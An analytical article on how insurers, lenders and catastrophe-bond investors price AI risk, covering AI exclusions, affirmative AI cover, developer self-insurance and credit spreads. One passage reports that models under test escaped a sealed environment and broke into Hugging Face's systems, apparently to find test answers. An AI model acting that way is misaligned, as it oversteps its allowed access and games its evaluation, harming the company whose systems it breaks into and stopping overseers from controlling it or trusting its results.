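Cyber insurance is still the most dependable cover for AI losses. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a review of the market in 2026 by the law firm Fenwick, finds that many cyber insurers treat AI as a new route to familiar losses such as data theft and fraud. Some have added wording to confirm that they will pay if a criminal uses a deepfake or an AI-driven attack. But PYMNTS cites a Financial Times report that other insurers want to cap AI losses in cyber policies, so a customer with $10 million of cyber cover might have much less for an AI incident. Cyber insurance has also never offered much cover for defamation or bad advice.

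Fenwick also warns that an insurer can remove AI cover without adding an exclusion, for example by narrowing a definition in the main text, or by asking about AI on the application form and later relying on the answer. A customer who checks only for a page headed "AI exclusion" could miss this.

In October 2025, before the Verisk forms took effect, the Geneva Association, a think tank funded by insurers, published a grid comparing 14 kinds of AI loss with eight types of business insurance. CSIS counts 13 of the 112 combinations as "available", 9 as "limited" and 90 as "excluded". The last figure overstates the gap in cover, because many of the 90 pair a loss with a policy that wouldn't cover it anyway, such as a patent dispute with employment insurance. It is more useful to look at whether a company could insure each loss under any policy. Injury, property damage, privacy breaches and discrimination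 in hiring all had at least one policy available, and companies could insure against patent claims through a specialist policy. A few AI losses had no cover under any of the eight types.

Affirmative AI cover, which names AI losses and promises to pay for them, is a small but growing business. The products differ mainly in what has to happen before the insurer pays:

| Seller | What triggers a payout | Main restriction |
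|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, since 2018 | The AI's accuracy or error rate is worse than an agreed level | Covers a specific use of AI |
| Armilla | The AI underperforms, makes something up or breaks a regulation | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Testudo, since January 2026 | Someone brings a claim over the AI's output | Only for companies that use AI, not those that develop it |
| AXA XL, since October 2024 | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, or a breach of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |
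| PICC, in China | AI content infringes intellectual property or harms someone's image or reputation | A pilot |

Armilla sells its policies on behalf of Chaucer and Axis Capital, which operate syndicates at Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors share unusual risks. AIUC offers the highest reported limit, $50 million, and insures the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. CFC, a specialist insurer, instead added AI cover to seven of its existing products in June 2026. Beazley has begun asking customers how they govern their use of AI before insuring them.

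The restrictions on these policies matter as much as their limits. AXA XL's cover doesn't help companies that only use ChatGPT, and most firms that might want the cover are in that position. Testudo fills some of that gap, but it excludes AI developers because, it says, traditional technology policies already cover them. AXA is one of the biggest filers of AI exclusions and was also one of the first large insurers to sell AI cover. It accepts some AI losses under a contract designed for them and secures the right to refuse others under other policies.

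Premiums would give evidence of different risks, depending on what triggers a payout. The premium for Munich Re's cover should reflect how often a model misses its accuracy target, even if nobody gets hurt. Testudo's premium should reflect how often its customers face lawsuits, which depends on what lawyers do as well as how the software performs.

Few prices are published. PYMNTS reports limits from $2 million to $50 million across Munich Re, Armilla and several start-ups, and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, but it doesn't match premiums to limits. If the cheapest policy cost $500 and covered $2 million, and the most expensive cost $400,000 and covered $50 million, the premiums would be 0.025% and 0.8% of the limits. Those percentages would be rough ceilings on the insurers' estimates of the yearly chance of a claim for the full limit, although a start-up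 might accept a loss to win its first customers.

Demand for AI cover seems strong, at least in a survey that didn't require anyone to pay. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six large markets. More than 90% said they needed cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Small firms may struggle to find this cover. Rosanes reports that contractors who lose AI cover can't buy a replacement from an "admitted" insurer, meaning one that submits its policies to state regulators. By contrast, when ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability policies, companies could already buy separate cyber insurance.

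### How the AI developers insure themselves

The companies that build the most advanced models have much larger potential losses than their customers, and far too little insurance to cover them. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), based on a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Another person who spoke to the newspaper said the real figure was much lower. The sources all agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses.

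Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that copyright suits from The New York Times and a group of authors could cost OpenAI billions of dollars. The family of a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT was also suing the company. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times the highest reported figure for OpenAI's insurance cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that Anthropic was using its own money to help pay the settlement.

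Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers lacked enough capacity (the capital they are willing to risk on one type of business) for model providers. The shortage is only part of the explanation. Insurance rarely covers a lawsuit that was already under way when the customer bought the policy, so new cover probably would not have helped OpenAI with its older copyright cases.

OpenAI considered insuring itself instead. The simplest method was to set aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. It also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by its only customer. Google, Meta and Microsoft have used captives for some of their cyber and other liability risks since the 2010s. A captive can buy reinsurance and may have tax advantages, but its owner still bears any loss that isn't reinsured. The premium a captive charges is weak evidence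 about risk because the buyer owns the insurer.

Developers also limit what they owe customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months. A firm that spends $20,000 a year on OpenAI's models and suffers a $5 million loss could recover at most $20,000 under the contract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft make an exception for claims that the AI's output infringed someone's intellectual property, and will protect business customers against them. For most other losses, the customer has to rely on its own insurance, where the exclusions apply.

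Anthropic has since warned investors that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning appears in the company's filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

### Do insurers name loss of control or extinction?

Most of the losses insurers write about are familiar. The Verisk forms concern injury, damage, defamation and invasion of privacy. Testudo's policy adds copyright and trademark infringement, leaks of protected information, and money lost because the AI was wrong. When insurers asked to exclude AI, they cited lawsuits such as Wolf River Electric's claim against Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-generated search summary. They also cited the Air Canada chatbot case, in which the airline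 lost 812 Canadian dollars, less than the deductible on many policies.

Exclusions have started to extend to AI agents too. Insuraviews found filings that define generative AI to include autonomous agents, and Verisk confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to CSIS, the incident raised a problem with some cyber and technology policies, which refer to the actions of a "user". Insurers chose that word with people in mind, and if it means an employee or contractor, an agent that acts on its own might not count. Whether a policy covers a real, if small, loss of control like this one may therefore depend on how it defines "user".

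Berkley's absolute exclusion comes closest to naming loss of control. It excludes claims that a company breached a duty over the "containment" of AI, and any demand that a company monitor, contain or respond to AI's effects. Berkley's lawyers probably adapted this list from the standard pollution exclusion in American liability policies, which has a very similar one covering demands to monitor, contain or respond to pollutants. The wording therefore may not mean that Berkley was worried about an AI escaping.

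The Verisk forms, Berkley's exclusion and the reported parts of AIG's filing don't mention human extinction. Other insurers' filings could, but that would be surprising, because Insuraviews found that most rely heavily on ISO's language. The wording is broad enough to apply to extinction without mentioning it. CG 40 47 excludes a death that arises out of generative AI whether the cause is a badly designed ladder or an engineered virus, and regardless of how many people die.

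The document that does mention extinction comes from an AI developer, Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that sell shares to the public have good reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders may sue over any they leave out. Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

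## Are AI exclusions evidence that insurers expect disaster?

Some commentators think insurers are excluding AI because they expect trouble. Wilkins, in *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*, describes insurers as "about the closest thing we have to rational actors" and notes that they believe in climate change because hurricanes and wildfires cost them money. The argument seems to imply that if insurers now want to avoid AI, everyone else should worry too. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* also calls the first exclusion filings a "clear signal", but only that AI will reshape commercial insurance.

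There is a good argument for treating AI exclusions as evidence that insurers expect disaster. Insurers make money by accepting risks, so they lose a sale when they refuse one. They employ specialists to estimate the chance of a loss, and they lose money if the estimate is too low. A refusal is therefore a revealed preference, and possibly an expensive one, since many corporate buyers say they would pay extra for AI cover.

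AI exclusions don't show that insurers have studied AI and found it dangerous. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the Lloyd's market in mid-2025 and warned that most answers reflected opinion rather than data, because insurers often can't tell whether a customer uses AI. The boards of the firms that run Lloyd's syndicates still rank AI as their second-biggest risk, after geopolitics. So insurers are worried, but they don't seem to have much evidence that other people lack.

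### What happened after earlier retreats

Opponents of nuclear power made the same argument about reactors. In the 1950s, most American power companies would not build them without affordable liability insurance, and insurers would not sell enough. Insurers had no accident records to price from, and one accident could cost more than all of them together were willing to risk on a single site. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what operators could owe and made them buy insurance. Insurers then pooled their capital to provide $60 million per reactor, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Congress has kept renewing the law, most recently until 2065.

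For decades, opponents argued that the law proved reactors were unsafe, because insurers would have fully covered safe ones. Supporters replied that insurers were short of data and capital, and that this had little to do with how safe reactors were.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes evidence that partly supports the opponents. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers put the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core at about 1 in 400 per year of operation. That was about fifty times the estimate of 1 in 20,000 in the government's main study. In 1992, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission looked back at actual incidents, and the insurers' figure turned out to be closer.

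The comparison probably makes the insurers look a little better than they should. Premiums include margins for capital and ambiguity, so their real estimate may have been lower than 1 in 400. The 1981 study also appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the premiums it used may already have reflected that accident. Still, this is the best historical case for taking insurers' pessimism seriously, but the evidence came from their premiums, not from their refusal to provide more cover, which gave outsiders no number to test.

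A reactor core can also be damaged without causing a public catastrophe. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, and nuclear liability insurance has been profitable overall. Insurers have gradually kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, so they seem to have become more confident in their prices. Yet after inflation, the most they will cover at one site has barely risen since 1957. Better knowledge of the odds did little to raise that limit, which suggests that capital was the main constraint.

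Insurers pulled back from covering terrorism only after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Before then, American insurers usually included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost, even after earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and insurers and reinsurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. At O'Hare airport in Chicago, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. The risk itself hadn't grown that much. Insurers had been ignoring it, and they started charging for it just after losing much of the capital they needed to cover it.

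The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer terrorism cover again and committed the federal government to paying most of the largest losses, without charging a premium in advance. Cover became easier to buy and prices fell over the following years, but this doesn't show that insurers thought attacks had become less likely, because taxpayers had taken on the worst of the risk. Trout and colleagues, cited by CSIS, warn that the programme works as a subsidy in practice. Britain had set up a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993, after IRA bombings in London drove reinsurers out of the market. In the two decades after 2001, the United States had no attack on the scale of September 11.

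An observer who relied on insurers' behaviour would have concluded that terrorism was a trivial risk in August 2001 and an enormous one that winter. Trout argues that insurers price risks fairly well once they have identified them, and fail badly with risks they haven't considered. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped because they had modelled pandemics for years, while property insurers lost heavily on policies that covered interrupted business. Insurers have certainly noticed AI, so by this account they should eventually price it competently. (Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and benefits if people believe this.)

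Insurers more often compare AI with cyber-attacks. The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, with narrow terms and low limits. Over the next two decades, insurers excluded digital losses from general liability policies while a separate cyber market grew, helped by data from large breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax.

Insurers had good reason to separate cyber losses from other losses. Browne Jacobson, a British law firm, notes that they lost large sums on cyber-attacks that their other policies covered by accident. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which Western governments blamed on Russia's military, caused about $3 billion of insured losses. The drug company Merck claimed roughly $1.4 billion of that under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war, and lost on appeal in 2023. They settled in January 2024, the day before New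 Jersey's supreme court was due to hear the case. By then, Lloyd's had required its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses, and to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from cyber policies.

Insurers did well on the separate cyber policies. In 2017, claims took only 32.4% of cyber premiums, compared with the 40% to 60% that insurers typically aim for. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced large attacks correctly, but Merck's claim alone was almost half of the NotPetya total, and it was made under property policies. Cyber claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and insurers raised their prices, but both claims and prices later fell. Insurers still found it profitable to cover cyber losses, even though some were very large.

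### Which explanation fits AI?

An insurer might exclude AI because it expects heavy losses, because it doesn't know the odds, because the losses could all arrive together, or because it wants to charge for AI separately. Each motive should leave different traces:

| Main reason for excluding AI | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Heavy expected losses | Insurers drop the uses with the worst claims first, and act quickly |
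| Unknown odds | Customers who let insurers test their AI can still get cover, and prices fall as data comes in |
| Correlated losses | Insurers cover individual mistakes but not the failure of a shared model, and limits stay low even when the odds are known |
| A separate product | The insurers that exclude AI also sell AI cover, and they exclude even trivial uses from older policies |

There is good evidence that insurers want to sell AI cover separately. AXA both excludes AI and insures it, and the products that Leung and colleagues catalogued suggest that other insurers do too. Tokio Marine has filed AI exclusions, while its Lloyd's business, Tokio Marine Kiln, offers cover for intellectual property disputes involving AI. Chubb has also filed exclusions, and it is one of the insurers behind a Google Cloud programme that added AI cover in May 2025. Eight products are sold as covering losses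 from hallucination, which is when an AI system states something false as fact. Those losses are also among the most obvious targets of the exclusions.

Leung and colleagues compared each AI threat with each product or exclusion and found a visible position in 461 cases. Of these, 52.7% were offers of cover, 19.7% were exclusions and the rest were unclear. These figures probably overstate how much cover exists, because the researchers relied on marketing material and more than half of the items they chose were AI insurance products. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry considers AI uninsurable.

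Abraham and Sharkey (2026) go further in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predicting that worries about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted" because a market will develop as it did for cyber. They may be right, but cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature. So far, as Erin Kenneally told Hinton, insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it.

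Heavy expected losses don't easily explain exclusions that cover trivial uses of AI. A builder who uses AI for one estimate, or a company with a spam filter, hardly threatens an insurer's finances. An insurer that can't see how its customers use AI might exclude all uses because sorting the harmless ones from the dangerous ones would cost too much. An insurer that plans to sell AI cover separately also has a reason to exclude all uses, so the breadth of an exclusion doesn't show which of these two motives is behind it.

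Some insurers cover AI when they can inspect it, which is consistent with their excluding it elsewhere because they don't know the odds of a loss. If they simply wanted to charge another premium, they would have less reason to care whether they could examine a customer's AI. Munich Re insures an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and AIUC requires its customers to pass an audit and quarterly outside tests. AXA XL covers companies that run their own models but not those that use somebody else's, which are much harder to check.

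The size of a typical loss is uncertain too. The claim against Google over its false search summary is more than 100,000 times as large as Air Canada's loss over its chatbot. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded, in an analysis cited by CSIS, that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk" for the most advanced models. Too few prices are public to show whether cover is getting cheaper as insurers learn more.

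Correlated losses explain why Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses when a shared model fails at many customers at once. They also fit the $25 million to $50 million limits on specialist policies, although an insurer unsure of the odds would keep its limits low too. But fear of correlated losses doesn't explain the broad exclusions. An insurer worried only about a shared failure could exclude that and still cover individual mistakes, whereas the Verisk and Berkley wordings exclude both.

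Some insurers do expect more claims. The number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo figures cited by CSIS. Insurers that exclude AI from architects' and engineers' policies point to research on how often it hallucinates. But these are ordinary losses, and insurers aren't behaving as if they expected a disaster this year. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers had still not taken a position on AI by September 2026. AIG obtained the right to exclude AI but said it had no plans to use it, whereas an insurer that expected ruinous claims would have used that right at the first renewal.

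Prices for catastrophe cover look more alarming. Trout estimates, based on conversations with insurers, that a leading AI developer would have to pay 6% to 10% of the limit each year for up to a few hundred million dollars of cover. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Probably no one would sell cover well above $500 million.

An insurer could charge even these prices without expecting catastrophe. In the earlier example, the insurer holds capital against the full limit, and investors want an extra 8 percentage points on that capital. It would charge about 7.4% of the limit if it thought a claim almost impossible, and 10% if it put the yearly chance at 2.8%. A real insurer can use some of the same capital to back other risks, so it might charge 10% because it thinks a claim is likelier than that, but most of the price might still pay for capital.

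The exclusions should therefore shift our beliefs a little. Suppose you initially see a 20% chance that insurers privately expect very large AI losses. You think they would file exclusions 90% of the time if they did, and 60% of the time if they didn't, because they might still be unsure of the odds or want to sell a separate product. The probability after seeing the filings is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%

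These inputs are invented, but the result will be modest whenever insurers have other good reasons to exclude AI. If insurers still refused to insure AI after inspecting it, even with a government covering the largest losses, that would be much stronger evidence that they expect disaster.

### Why extinction hardly affects an insurer

An insurer that took the risk of human extinction seriously would still have little commercial reason to mention it in its policies. Suppose it sells a $1 million policy with a 2% chance of a total loss from an ordinary AI accident, so its expected claims are $20,000. If it also believes there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone that year before anyone can claim, and the two risks are independent, its expected claims fall by 5% to $19,000. The insurer's owners would also die in an extinction, but refusing to sell the policy wouldn't prevent that.

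Policy limits have a similar effect on disasters that some people survive, because the insurer owes no more than the limit, however many people die. If many policies pay out together, the insurer's losses stop when it runs out of money, and the victims bear the rest. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a legal cap on what AI developers would owe after a catastrophe, partly because insurance without one would be unaffordable. Under this proposal, governments would handle whatever private insurers couldn't cover.

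The probabilities are also small over the length of a policy. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.07% a year, or 1 in 1,400. Even if such a catastrophe produced a full claim, it would add $700 to the expected cost of a $1 million policy. Insurers commonly plan for the worst loss they expect once in 100 or 250 years, so many would leave out a catastrophe this unlikely. If the danger grew, they could raise the price or stop selling when the policy expired.

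A belief in extinction could still affect insurance indirectly, because someone who expects AI to escape human control might also expect smaller disasters first, with survivors who make claims. Trout and colleagues treat loss of control as one of several catastrophic AI risks that need special arrangements, such as catastrophe bonds, government support or an insurer owned by the AI developers. They also think ordinary AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030. People in the insurance business can evidently take loss of control seriously and still want to insure AI. They don't mention extinction, but we would expect that whether they thought its probability was zero or 10%.

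## What do credit spreads and catastrophe bonds say about AI?

Most prices for AI insurance are private, but anyone can look up the interest rates that companies pay when they borrow to build AI. A company's credit spread is the extra interest it pays above what a safe borrower, such as the US government, pays. Lenders charge this extra interest mainly because the company might not repay them, so an analyst can use the spread to estimate the probability of default.

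Suppose a company borrows $100 for a year at a spread of 150 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), which comes to $1.50. If it defaults, its lenders expect to recover 40% of their money and lose $60. The $1.50 makes up for the average loss if the chance of default is 1.50/60, or 2.5%. In general,

yearly default probability ≈ spread / (1 − recovery)

At 2.5% a year, the company's chance of defaulting within five years is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. The same formula works for credit default swaps, whose buyers pay a yearly percentage of the debt they insure.

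These are risk-neutral probabilities, and lenders almost certainly think the real ones are lower. Companies tend to default in recessions, when investors have already lost money elsewhere, so lenders want more than the expected loss. But spreads seem too high even after allowing for that. On the bonds of financially strong companies, they have long been several times the losses from default, and standard models explain only part of the gap, which economists call the credit spread puzzle. Some of the rest probably compensates lenders for owning bonds that are harder to sell than government debt. Lenders who charge 150 basis points may well think the yearly chance of default is below 1%. The puzzle is smaller for financially weak companies, where defaults account for more of the spread.

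### Lending to the AI boom

Investors watch Oracle most closely. The software company is borrowing heavily to build data centres, many of them for OpenAI. On 4 December 2026 the price of a five-year swap on Oracle's debt reached a record 384.87 basis points, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, which summarises a Reuters report. With 40% recovery, that implies a 28% chance of default within five years, but nobody knows what lenders would recover:

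| Recovery if Oracle defaults | Implied chance of default per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8% | 22% |
| 40% | 6.4% | 28% |
| 60% | 9.6% | 40% |

If Oracle failed because demand for AI was weak, its data centres would be hard to sell. A low recovery therefore seems plausible, which would imply a lower probability of default. Any risk premium would mean that investors believe the probability is lower still. S&P still rates the debt BBB-, the lowest grade above junk.

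The same swap cost 198 basis points on 17 July, as the Chinese news service 财联社 reported in *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”* (2026), so the price nearly doubled in under five months. If the risk premium and the expected recovery hadn't changed, this would mean investors thought default was nearly twice as likely. But the premium may well have risen. The news service describes Oracle as the credit market's main gauge of AI risk, so some investors may buy its swaps to protect their other AI investments, which would push up the price even if nobody thought Oracle was more likely to default.

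Lenders have reason to worry about Oracle's finances. The company has $125.3 billion of debt and spent $5.4 billion more than it brought in during its latest reported quarter, according to *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. It has also committed to $288 billion of data-centre leases that haven't started yet, more than twice its debt. Management doesn't expect to bring in more cash than it spends until the second half of the 2028 financial year.

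Much of the money for this has to come from OpenAI. It accounts for about half of Oracle's expected future revenue and, as of July, had never made a profit. The December record came after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. In July, lenders charged Oracle far more than they charged other large technology companies, so Oracle's spread reflects its dependence on one customer as well as the prospects of AI in general.

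The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies, or "hyperscalers", to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds. The Bank estimates the companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, as EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports. This figure is the total they might have to pay, not a forecast of losses.

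The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was now more likely to spread to others. (Financing is circular when, for example, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products.) The Bank was concerned about how quickly companies can build data centres and how much of their investment will turn into earnings.

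### Danger and disappointment

AI borrowers' spreads depend on whether AI earns enough to repay the debt. That is a different question from whether AI is dangerous, and the answers can easily point in opposite directions:

| What happens | Can AI borrowers repay? | Likely effect on their spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Customers want less AI than lenders expected | Some can't | Wider |
| AI works very well, but competition drives its price down | The weaker ones can't | Wider for the weaker ones |
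| AI is very profitable and causes some bad accidents | Mostly | Little change, or narrower |
| AI causes an accident so bad that governments close data centres | Many can't | Much wider |
| AI is very profitable until it kills everyone | Yes, until then | Narrower beforehand |

Oracle's credit spread widened in July partly because the Chinese company Moonshot had released a strong new model, Kimi K3, which made investors doubt that American companies would earn enough from their huge spending on AI. Reading the wider spread as a sign that AI was disappointing or becoming dangerous would have been a mistake.

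A lender who feared an accident followed by a shutdown would have reason to charge more. But the spread would combine that fear with everyone else's doubts about revenue, and the news that moved Oracle's spread in July and December was about competition and sales. The December price could therefore be consistent with almost any belief about loss of control.

The Bank of England also treats the two risks separately in its report. It discusses AI debt as a source of financial stress, and warns that more capable AI agents, some of which have proved hard to control, are making cyber-attacks and operational failures a bigger threat to financial stability. Investors can bet on cyber losses more directly through catastrophe bonds.

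### A price with an estimate attached

The sponsor of a catastrophe bond, usually an insurer, sets up a separate company that sells the bond to investors and keeps their money in safe assets. Investors earn the interest on those assets plus a spread, which the sponsor pays like an insurance premium. If a disaster defined in the bond's terms happens, the sponsor takes some or all of the money. Otherwise investors get it back when the bond matures.

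Before investors bid, a specialist firm models the risk and estimates the yearly expected loss as a share of the money invested. The trade press often reports this estimate along with the spread, so outsiders can compare the two, which is rarely possible with an insurance premium. The multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss. A multiple of one would mean that investors earned nothing for taking the risk.

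In December 2025 Beazley, a large cyber insurer, raised $300 million to cover its losses from a major cyber event until the end of 2028. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025) gives the terms, from which we can work out the multiples:

| Class of notes | Investors start paying when one event costs Beazley | Modelled chance per year | Expected loss per year | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
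| A | $1 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $600 million | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $500 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

Anyone who assumed that the whole 7% spread on Class A was for expected losses would have overstated the modelled risk more than eightfold. If the model is right, investors can expect to earn between 6.2 and 8.5 percentage points a year more than on safe assets, close to the 8 points in the earlier example of an insurer with enough capital to pay every claim. Investors in catastrophe bonds also put up the full amount in advance, which, as Trout and colleagues point out, makes the bonds more expensive than ordinary reinsurance. As in the insurer example, the price falls proportionally much less than the expected loss as the notes get safer, so the safest notes have the highest multiple.

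Cyber bonds are expensive even for this market, where spreads have historically been about two to five times expected loss. The best comparison may be terrorism, which is also deliberate and hard to model. Pool Re, the British terrorism scheme, sold a bond in 2026 with a spread of 5.5%, or 2.18 times its expected loss, according to Artemis' *Pool Re secures £100m of terrorism retro*. That implies an expected loss of about 2.5%, close to the 2.05% on Beazley's Class C notes, but Beazley's notes paid almost twice as much. A 2026 bond covering storms and earthquakes in North America had an expected loss of 4.8% and paid 8.75%, only 1.8 times as much, according to Artemis' *LGT reinsurer Lumen Re secures $175m of retro*.

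Investors might be charging more for cyber risk because they think the model understates the danger. If they wanted the same multiple as on the terrorism bond, a 10.5% spread would mean they expected to lose 4.8% a year, more than double the modelled figure. But they might accept the modelled figure and still want extra because they are unsure of it, like the actuaries who charged more when experts disagreed. Man Group, an investment manager that buys these bonds, told Artemis that the higher spreads compensate for limited data and for models that investors don't yet fully trust. Investors may also want extra because a major cyber-attack could hurt share prices, which an earthquake usually doesn't.

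Early trading suggests that at least some of the premium was for novelty. In late 2023, insurers sold the first four cyber bonds under Rule 144A, which allows sales to large institutions, for a total of $415 million. By mid-2024 all the cyber bonds were trading above face value, and Dirk Schmelzer of the fund manager Plenum told Artemis that the original spreads might have included a "novelty premium". Investors were still keen in December 2025, when Beazley raised $300 million instead of the $200 million it had planned, and paid a spread on Class C below the 10.75% to 11.75% it had first offered.

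### Did cyber bonds react to AI in 2026?

The Bank of England judged in November that cyber risks had risen significantly, partly because of AI, but there is little evidence that investors demanded higher spreads in response. No insurer sold a cyber bond under Rule 144A in the first eight months of 2026. In Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026), Brittany Baker of the cyber modelling company CyberCube said around September that ordinary reinsurance had become so cheap that insurers had less need for bonds. Investors wanted to buy more bonds than were available. Neither the cheap reinsurance nor the demand for bonds suggests that people with money at stake were alarmed, at least up to then.

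Spreads across the whole catastrophe bond market also fell during the autumn. By the end of October they were at their lowest since 2017 (Evans 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*), and they kept falling for most of November. But spreads often fall when the hurricane season ends. Most catastrophe bonds cover natural disasters, so a large move in cyber bonds might not show up in the overall figure.

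Even a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks might not affect the bonds much. Beazley's notes pay per occurrence, which means that a single event has to cost at least $500 million. If attackers used AI to carry out fifty unconnected attacks costing Beazley $20 million each, it would lose $1 billion and investors would lose nothing. Willard (2026), in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*, reports that Man Group expected existing bonds to cope with models like Claude Mythos, Anthropic's advanced cybersecurity model. It pointed to the per-occurrence terms and the large losses needed before investors pay, according to Artemis. (Man Group invests in catastrophe bonds, so it has a reason to be reassuring.)

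A bond from the insurer Chubb should be more sensitive to frequent attacks than Beazley's because it adds up losses over a year, the first cyber bond under Rule 144A to do so. *The insurer is the first to sponsor a cyber catastrophe bond* (2025) reports that Chubb raised $150 million at the low end of the expected price range. If investors came to expect many more medium-sized attacks, the bond's price should fall relative to Beazley's.

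The next good test is a new bond from Beazley. *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (Evans, 2026) reports that the company set out on 23 November 2026 to raise at least $200 million. Catastrophe bonds in general have become cheaper for sponsors this year, so higher multiples than last December's would suggest that investors have become more worried about cyber-attacks than the modellers have. If the modelled expected loss also rises, the modellers have become more worried too.

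### Could there be a catastrophe bond for AI?

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that the leading AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds that would pay out after an AI disaster. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to an independent index of its safety practices, so safer companies would pay less. The article estimates that if five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. That would be useful after a serious accident, but it is at most a third of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

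The hard part is the trigger. AI Frontiers considers three options:

| Trigger | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Damages that a court awards | Matches the developer's liability | Victims and investors could wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI acquiring resources without permission | Fast | The event may not match the harm |
| Total AI losses across the industry | No need to decide which developer was at fault | A careless developer shares the cost with careful ones |

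Leung and colleagues think AI bonds don't exist yet because nobody has found a measurable trigger that the market accepts. A bond triggered by outages, for example, might pay when an AI provider went offline for a day at little cost to its customers, but not when a model stayed online and gave subtly wrong answers that cost them a lot. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk, and it already affects cyber cover. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) gives the example of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty security update crashed millions of Windows computers. Hannover Re had recently sold a small bond that paid if a major American cloud provider's data centres went down for long enough. A bond like that might not pay after an event like CrowdStrike, because the computers failed while the cloud kept running.

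If developers wrote their own triggers, investors could demand higher spreads for vague ones. But two developers might then pay different spreads because their triggers were worded differently, and outsiders would learn little about which company was more dangerous.

The likely buyers of AI catastrophe bonds are hedge funds and funds that specialise in catastrophe bonds. The specialists like hurricane risk because hurricanes rarely cause stock market crashes, whereas a serious AI disaster would probably cause losses on AI shares and the bond at the same time. Investors would therefore want a larger risk premium. AI Frontiers suggests that they could hedge by betting against technology shares, though this would lose money if AI companies kept doing well. Adverse selection would be a problem here too, since developers know more about their models than investors do.

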